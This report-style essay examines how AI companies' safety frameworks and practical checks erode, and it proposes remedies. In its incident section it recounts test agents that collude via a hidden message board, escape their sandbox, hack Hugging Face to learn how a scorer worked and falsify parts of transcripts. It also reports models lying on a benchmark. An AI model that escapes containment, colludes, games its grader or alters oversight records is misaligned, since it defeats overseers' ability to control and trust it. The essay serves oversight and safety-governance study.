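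For Google DeepMind and Meta, the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. According to the institute, the company had by then effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, but it had also extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company. It added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. The institute's summary also shows that an earlier version named the councils that would approve the response to a dangerous model, while the current one leaves this to "the appropriate governance function". That vaguer wording makes it harder to tell later whether anyone skipped a step.

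Meta rewrote its framework the same month. Reviewers praised its stronger analysis of how disasters might happen and its new section on losing control of AI. They criticized it for going back on its commitment to pause, narrowing the risks it covers and not disclosing its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote that it wants to work with trusted researchers on better ways to assess those risks, which may explain why it didn't disclose the thresholds.

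Both companies widened what they look for but promised less about what they will do when they find it. New safety information could explain the wider coverage. It is harder to see how that information could explain the weaker promises, but neither the timing nor the index's summaries show that the companies weakened them because of rivals. The test therefore does not settle whether either company's changes reflect erosion or learning.

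### When practice changes but the wording does not

A company can weaken a check without revising its commitments. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some OpenAI staff had felt pressed to finish safety testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, days before OpenAI revised its framework, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. Both accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI denied cutting corners in the first case and pointed to more efficient, automated tests in the second.

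Automation could explain much of the difference, but less for work that people do by hand. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how long its deeper studies take and how often a release goes ahead before they finish. It has disclosed one such fact, telling the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests relate to use by its own staff, so OpenAI may be no worse than the rest.

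Google faced a complaint about a missing safety report. It has committed to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The February 2026 version of Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after Deep Think's release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

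If Google's second statement is right, it ran the tests and only the public report was late. That would be a smaller failure than skipping the tests, but for a week outsiders could not tell which had happened.

OpenAI had a different dispute the same month, over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the requirement was ambiguously worded and was meant only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both found the wording unambiguous.

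The lack of a test worked in favor of release, whether or not the framework was meant to work that way. Six months later, under the same framework, OpenAI treated a similar uncertainty about Astra as a reason for alarm, which shifted the burden of proof to showing that the model was safe.

The clearest breach was at xAI. In August 2025, the company adopted a rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That result could be luck, but xAI may also have trained the model until it passed.

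Barkett and colleagues' test cannot settle any of these cases, because it requires a revision that can be dated. xAI's breach also doesn't look like normalization, because the rule was only a week old and nobody had time to get used to breaking it.

### Rules that changed after Anthropic fell short of them

In its 2024 review, Anthropic published its four lapses and what it did after each one, which connects its practice with the wording of its commitments.

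Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests after one round ran late, and dropped the sixfold buffer after failing to design one set of tests around it. It also clarified whether replacing its placeholder tasks required a policy update. It increased supervision only in response to the missing techniques for drawing out a model's ability, by starting to track such gaps systematically.

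In two of the four cases, practice fell short of the rule, no harm followed, and the company relaxed the rule. Vaughan described the same sequence at NASA, and it required no action by a rival. But a sensible company would also relax a bad rule in this way. Anthropic had a good technical reason to drop the buffer, since nobody could calculate it. The case for the longer interval is weaker. The three-day delay let staff improve the tests, but one such improvement is weak evidence for waiting an extra three months.

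Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. These goals can conflict, because staff have more trouble noticing when they have departed from a flexible rule. Under the 2023 policy, the deadline was strict enough for the company to find that it was three days late. Under the 2025 version, the company aimed to finish a full round of testing "ideally" within about a month, so a team could finish a week later than that without anyone having to record a lapse.

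## OpenAI's 2026 security incident: the missed warnings and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI staff had first seen agents breaking the company's rules more than six weeks earlier, and twice before the break-in, staff let tests continue after finding signs of trouble. These were ordinary decisions by people on duty and didn't require revising a safety framework. OpenAI later gave the dates of most of them in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

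### From the first warning to the break-in

Most of the trouble came from tests using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. It also intended each agent to work alone. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

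| Date | Signal | Who knew | Decision | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | One internal team | Training and tests continue | A clear rule for passing such reports on |
| June 27 | A security alert about activity inside the research network | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym | The run continues | A rule for when to stop a run, and who decides |
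| July 4–7 | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | Responders and the leaders in charge of them | Repair, then restart | A review of earlier warnings before the restart |
| July 8–13 | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | None | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent | OpenAI, as a customer | It asks whether its own data is safe | The same monitoring |
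| July 19–20 | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security team | It stops the tests and finds the link | None; the alarm worked, but late |

The alarm also worked on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders followed the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a shared software service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. This may be the most important decision in the sequence, but it is easy to miss because it appears in the text of the technical report but not in the report's closing table of key events or the blog post's 16-event timeline.

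A week later, on July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and told the vendor about the flaw. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and importance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of the response, although the June 27 responders had seen it. Tests resumed on July 7, and by early on July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

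Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also missed a warning. Its security system connected the first signals but ranked the alert too low to wake the on-call team, according to the company's analysis, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026).

OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Between those times, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day, OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in.

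OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so catching this incident is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. Earlier detection also wouldn't have been enough by itself, since people had noticed the behavior in May and again in June.

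### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

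In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered warning a person, but none that warned anyone, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, but their refusals alerted nobody. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. This could remove one cause of the incident, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board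 were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The outside investigation is much less helpful on why people let the tests continue. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. The training incidents in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting choices.

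Almost everything publicly known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Its account is fairly unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether there were other warnings.

### Which explanation fits

Technical surprise explains much of the incident. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was so startled by the scale of the attack and the cooperation it involved that she wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* for Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for failing to predict that hundreds of separate test runs would organize themselves.

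But surprise explains the later decisions less well. The behavior was new in late May. By July 5, responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, after closing the routes it knew about but without understanding what the agents had been doing together.

The warnings were missed partly because different people handled each one. One team saw rule-breaking during training, on-call staff saw suspicious network activity, and the July responders saw a broken service. Each group could treat its own problem as fairly contained. The leaders in charge in July also lacked information that others in the company had, which fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy.

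On June 27, the people who advised continuing had the main facts in front of them, so structural secrecy doesn't explain their advice. Signs of hacking may have looked normal to them because models are supposed to hack during the ExploitGym test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for when staff must pass a concern on, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. That suggests the on-call staff had little guidance.

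Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, compared 18 AI incidents from 2026 with theories from criminology and safety research. They see an "incubation period" at OpenAI, the scholar Barry Turner's term for a time in which warnings build up unrecognized. They are more cautious about normalization of deviance, which they write "remains a hypothesis" because one episode per company cannot show repeated acceptance and there is no long record of decisions to test it against.

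This episode contains at least two decisions to carry on, but they don't clearly show normalization. Different people seem to have made them for different reasons, and the July responders tried to fix the problem instead of accepting it. Showing normalization would require evidence that staff tolerated the agents' behavior because earlier cases had done no harm. The best candidate for those earlier cases is cheating on tests, which models had done for years, usually in trivial ways. Staff could have taken the message board for another example. Records of how they handled similar alerts before June would help settle this and show whether June 27 stands out only in hindsight.

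Lemieux and Abouzeid's own evidence has a similar gap, because they studied incidents that companies or investigators had noticed and made public, with no comparison group of warnings that staff handled well. They also concede that ordinary technical explanations, such as flawed rewards in training, fit much of the record as well as their theories do.

The incident is only partly an example of erosion. The lack of monitoring wasn't erosion, because there is no sign that monitors had ever covered these tests. The isolated environment is a better example. OpenAI designed it around its understanding of the threat at the time, and it became less effective as the models got better at finding holes in it, even though nobody had weakened it.

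Stopping the run on June 27 might have prevented the break-in two weeks later, but not if OpenAI had then made the same repairs it made in July. Those repairs failed about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI needed to scrutinize the restart as closely as the decision to stop.

### What OpenAI changed

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked away the models. It missed one version, which it found and shut down on July 29. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

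On August 7, OpenAI also announced that it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a related research model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on July 19. OpenAI cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for the slowdown, so nobody can tell how much the incident alone would have changed.

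OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face tests.

The 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts would probably have helped on July 19, when responders took more than five hours to start stopping the tests. It is less certain that it would have helped on June 27, because OpenAI might have graded that alert as less severe. The June alarm was real, but the test was supposed to involve hacking, so someone could also have called the alarm a false positive and let the run continue, if they took "false positive" to mean that what happened was acceptable rather than that nothing happened. By November, OpenAI had made one such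 decision automatic, with a pause whenever a research model reaches the internet.

### A second escape in September

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at the end of the month. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the research model had contacted another company's chatbot.

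After the July incident, OpenAI cut many of the connections that a model might use to get online, but it kept some for recording results, logging and checking identities. When it later had its own agents attack these services, they found flaws in almost all of them that allowed limited internet access. The first round of repairs had therefore left a weakness of the same kind, within about two months of the accident. This looks more like incomplete learning than forgetting, since OpenAI kept the connections for practical reasons while it was still tightening its security.

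It is encouraging, though, that OpenAI responded more cautiously in September than in June. In June, responders found agents using a shared service to move around inside the network, and the run continued. In September, OpenAI responded to a limited escape by pausing its most important training for three or four weeks. Reuters reported that training had resumed by October 23, without internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments. OpenAI's attacking agents had still found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

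Astra's delay was fairly short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, three months after the slowdown, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. The release could reflect fading caution, but OpenAI may also have finished the work it had stopped to do. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point in August in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period.

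The incident also seems to have affected other companies. Anthropic paused some training after agent incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had found four cases in which its models reached real systems during security tests. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to us".

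### The statements of September 12

On September 12, the leaders of four competing AI companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of new models. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, then wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in the early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct that evening.

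Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. The others' support was less of a change, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among nearly 1,400 technology company employees who had asked the US government in July to start planning for a coordinated slowdown.

These statements are weak evidence that the companies had become more careful. In the remarks Berkowitz reports, none of the four named a date, a model or a length of delay. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz thinks publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian rivals allows. This limit is much like the conditions about rivals in Anthropic's revised safety framework.

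David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. OpenAI did stop some training later that month without a law requiring it to. But it was reacting to a particular escape, so this doesn't show that it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

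Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Investors had expected a very large offering, so the commitment was costly. He may have had other reasons for waiting, but a postponed share sale is easier to check than support for a slower pace.

### How long caution lasts

Caution after an accident tends to fade, according to Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They developed the idea from NASA, which became more careful after losing Challenger and then lost a second shuttle 17 years later. In their account, a serious error makes a company focus more on safety and less on other goals, such as efficiency or new products. The effect weakens with time, the company returns to its other goals, and it eventually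 makes another serious error.

The researchers tested this on every drug company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time* counts 146 such companies, 33% of which had a serious drug error in those years. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers used as a measure of attention to innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, both used as measures of attention to safety.

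This is better evidence than a set of accident histories, because about two-thirds of the companies had no serious error and the researchers did not choose companies for having failed. But the companies' motives are uncertain. A company might run more trials because regulators or courts demand them, and stop when the demands stop, without anyone inside having learned or forgotten much. The data also cover only eight years, less than half the time between NASA's two shuttle losses, so they can show caution weakening but not a cycle as long as NASA's. Nor do they show how many months at an AI company correspond to a year at a drug company.

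Polidoro names complacency after a long period without errors as the most common cause of forgetting. UT News also lists staff turnover, reorganization, new executives and tension with investors. OpenAI had several of these even when it was most cautious. Axios reported that by mid-August its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work had recently left. But postponing the share sale should prevent some investor pressure for a while. Journalists and government agencies can also hold a company to its promises, and both were paying OpenAI plenty of attention.

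The speed of the response may also matter. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* concludes that a delay in responding to an error strongly affects how well an organization learns in later cycles. This result comes from a theoretical model, so it is only a reason to look closely at delays. OpenAI stopped the tests in July, about eight weeks after the first known warning, but responded to the September escape within the month.

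The record up to December 2026 shows that the accident made OpenAI more careful for at least three months, which is too short a period to detect the fading that Haunschild and colleagues describe. The internet ban could be an early test, because OpenAI has promised to keep it only until it considers its safeguards strong enough. If OpenAI lifts the ban after its attacking agents have repeatedly failed to find a way out, it will have learned something. If it lifts the ban while they are still finding ways out and a release is running late, its caution will probably have faded.

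## What keeps safety checks in place

OpenAI's ban on internet access for its research models will last only as long as the company's leaders insist on it. Several remedies depend less on people staying cautious. Each interrupts the erosion of safety checks at a different point, though the remedies can erode too.

### The burden of proof

A rule about the burden of proof determines what a company does when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company builds 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Its tests correctly classify 70 and are inconclusive for the other 30, three of which are dangerous. If people who want to stop a release must prove danger, the company releases all 30, including the three dangerous models. If people who want to proceed must prove safety, it holds back all 30, including 27 safe ones.

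Holding back models with inconclusive test results is expensive, but the expense makes it easier to notice when the tests get worse. Suppose they get worse until 60 results are inconclusive, six of them for dangerous models. A company that releases such models anyway would now release six dangerous ones instead of three, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it held them back, it would delay 60 models, and its managers would complain about the tests until somebody repaired them.

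Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users before many. If each stage goes ahead unless someone proves the last one failed, the company repeats the mistake NASA made the night before Challenger's launch. They would require fresh evidence of safety at each stage and treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof".

The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from disasters in which the burden of proof had shifted, not from comparisons between organizations with and without such a rule. Managers can also keep the rule on paper while accepting weaker and weaker proof. Karnofsky described that kind of pressure at Anthropic. The standard is harder to lower after a test if the company wrote down beforehand which results would count as proof.

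### Authority to stop work

Somebody has to judge the proof, and at NASA the manager who granted waivers for the booster seals also ran the booster project. In 2003, the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to take responsibility for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

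NASA first gave this power to specialists under its chief engineer. It later routed the authority through the heads of its field centers, separately from the shuttle program's managers. In June 2006, before the second flight after Columbia, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching because foam could still break off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

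The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But his decision did not erode the safety check, because two senior officials had recorded their objection and he had to accept the risk openly. In 1986, Thiokol's objection never reached the launch director. NASA's reform made objections much harder to lose, but did not give objectors a veto.

Barkett and colleagues want stronger safeguards at AI companies. They say managers under pressure to release a model should not be able to override the people with authority to halt it. Staff should also be able to file a formal objection that the company must answer in writing and pass to someone outside the release team. Formal independence may not be enough. FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX, even though none of them worked for Boeing.

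This authority can weaken without a reorganization if its holders depend on the release team for budgets or promotions, or if they go so long without stopping anything that doing so feels extreme. A company can reduce the second problem by running drills in which staff halt a real training run for an hour.

### Near-miss reports

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

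The FAA opened a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Its staff remove names from the reports and warn the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system interrupts erosion early by sharing one crew's warning with others who could use it.

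People have filed more than two million reports, which shows that the protection encourages them to come forward. But because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate from the reports how common a hazard is or how many crashes the system has prevented.

Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault equivalent for AI. Such a system would have many incidents to record. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May 2026 report documented 44 in which companies' AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments or tried to hide what they had done. Four companies volunteered information for the report, but a permanent system would need a way for rivals to share warnings without revealing technical secrets.

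AI companies, unlike airlines, also have to contend with agents that may alter the record of a near miss they were involved in. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

Staff report fewer near misses when they see that nobody acts on their reports, or when a manager punishes even one person for reporting. The lower count can look like progress. To check whether near misses have really declined, a company can have someone search a random sample of logs for them and compare the result with what staff reported.

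### Spare time and staff

A company gains little from reports and alerts if nobody has time to read them. Suppose a reviewer can close an average of 10 alerts an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and handling times vary randomly, the average time from an alert's arrival to its closing is 1/(10 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of alerts arriving per hour. That is 30 minutes at eight alerts an hour and two hours at 9.5. A 19% increase in alerts therefore quadruples the average time, even though the reviewer still closes them all eventually.

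Hospitals provide some evidence that spare staff save lives. Linda Aiken and colleagues reported in 2002 that each extra surgical patient per nurse in Pennsylvania hospitals was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days, though hospitals with more nurses may have been better in other ways. California has enforced minimum numbers of nurses per patient since 2004, so laws can protect spare capacity as well as individual checks.

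Spare capacity is probably the easiest remedy to lose, because cutting it saves money immediately and doesn't break any rules. A limit on how long alerts may wait protects it better than a fixed headcount, because the number of alerts can grow while the number of staff stays the same.

### A register of exceptions

An exception is permission to proceed without a required safety check. A hypothetical company keeps a register of exceptions, each with an owner, a reason and an expiry date no more than three months away. One entry lets the head of testing skip a three-week trial with volunteers until March 31, because the laboratory that runs it is full. On that date, the owner must restore the check or request a renewal. If renewals rise two quarters in a row, someone outside the release team reviews the whole register.

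| Quarter | Exceptions carried over | New exceptions | Checks restored | Exceptions renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, if nobody acts | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5, if nobody acts | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A manager who counts only new exceptions sees six every quarter. But renewals rise from one to two to four, so the review begins after the third quarter, before any accident. Without the review, the company would have 12 exceptions in force by the fifth quarter, twice as many as in the first.

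The reviewers might find that three of the four renewals concern the volunteer trial. The company could then pay for a second laboratory or argue openly that it no longer needs the trial. Some reviews will find nothing, because random fluctuation alone would make the number of renewals rise across any given three quarters up to one time in six. That rate of false alarms is tolerable when a review takes a few days.

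NASA's launch constraint on the booster seals would have triggered this kind of review in 1985, since Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. But waivers on a register can still go unreviewed, and expiry dates help only if someone sometimes refuses to renew a waiver. The Columbia board found that more than a third of the waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts had gone ten years without a review.

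Lemieux and Abouzeid make a similar argument about AI agents that depart from their instructions. People can review and correct a departure that is open, logged, limited in scope and subject to appeal, but not a covert one. They add that being visible doesn't make a departure acceptable. Likewise, recording an exception to a safety check doesn't make the exception acceptable.

The register misses anything that nobody regards as an exception. Alaska Airlines would have had nothing to enter when it lengthened its greasing intervals, because each longer interval became the rule. A company could also empty its register by loosening its rules, so it should log rule changes alongside exceptions. The lack of monitoring in OpenAI's July tests wouldn't have appeared in the register either, since apparently no rule required monitoring. Nor would the register show that a test no longer catches anything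 if staff still run it in full. Staff can also keep the count of renewals low by letting an exception expire and opening a nearly identical one the next day.

### Outside audits

Auditors can look for what a company's own records leave out. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objects that AI companies decide what the public learns about their failures. Outsiders have already found problems that insiders missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reports that both efforts found new weaknesses.

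The accuracy of an audit depends largely on who hires the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so auditors of AI companies may find it even easier to give overly favorable reports.

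Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. By the end of January, they are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that worked badly in Gujarat.

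Barkett and colleagues recommend paying evaluators from sources other than the companies they evaluate, and giving them access that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. Audits can still erode as auditors get used to a company and look in the same places every year. Rotating auditors and planting faults for them to find both help.

### Independent investigation

Investigators ask why a particular check failed, unlike auditors, who look at a company's checks in general. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI first described the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies log serious misbehavior by their agents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases.

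Those researchers would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

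OpenAI gave METR's team part of this in late July and August. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days there, and OpenAI invited them back twice. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and provided computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. They took no payment. But they could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and the planned repairs were out of scope. As a result, they described in detail what the agents did but wrote much less about why the agents did it or whether the repairs would work.

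Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their view that no government agency now has both the mandate and the expertise for this work. The investigator could compel documents and testimony only after an incident that met a clear trigger, and only about that incident. The law would protect some confidential information.

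The NTSB's report on Alaska Airlines flight 261 traced 15 years of changes to the plane's maintenance, which shows what such powers can achieve. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the Department of Transportation must by law answer its recommendations within 90 days, so it can't refuse them silently. To stop erosion before a disaster, near misses would also have to trigger an AI investigator's inquiries. Otherwise, the investigator might not have looked at OpenAI's June 27 alert until after the break-in.

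### What common minimums would change

Even if a company adopts all these remedies, a rival can skip them, save the expense and release sooner. A legal minimum limits how much the rival can skip.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If a law forbids any level below 0.5, the second team can go no lower, so the leader can choose almost 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2) and still win. The risk then falls to about 30%. The value of the race rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 for the leader, and from 0.2 to about 0.35 for the second team. Both teams benefit from the law, and neither could achieve the same result with a promise of its own.

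In this calculation, the leader becomes safer than the law requires because it no longer needs to guard against an extremely reckless rival. Real companies might instead aim only for the legal minimum. The benefit also disappears if the law doesn't cover a team near the front, perhaps because it is in another country, or if inspectors can't tell whether a company complies.

### The law in December 2026

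CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Doing so prevents some silent lapses, but a company that writes its own framework can also weaken it. The proposals before the US Congress would go further, though none is law.

| Rule | Status | Provision that could stop a check from lapsing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
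| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must follow their framework, review it yearly and publish reasons for material changes within 30 days | A company can weaken its framework if it explains why |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Signatories proceed only if they find the risk acceptable, and review departures from their framework at least yearly | The company judges what is acceptable |
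| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; power to block release | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Relies on outside organizations for testing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

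SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mainly covers events that have already caused harm, so it leaves out most near misses. It does include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of this size.

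The EU code puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, at least formally. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three American proposals. It would let the government require specified levels of human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but the other measures would take 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly companies release new models.

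None of the three would override stronger state laws, but earlier drafts would have. A June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A federal minimum that replaces a stricter state law can therefore remove a check it was meant to secure.

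A legal check can also lapse because the government lacks the staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed requirement to test models before release, which would lapse if the government's evaluator missed a deadline. It concluded that the requirement's strength would be limited by the evaluator's capacity to keep up with new models.

### Box-ticking and incumbents

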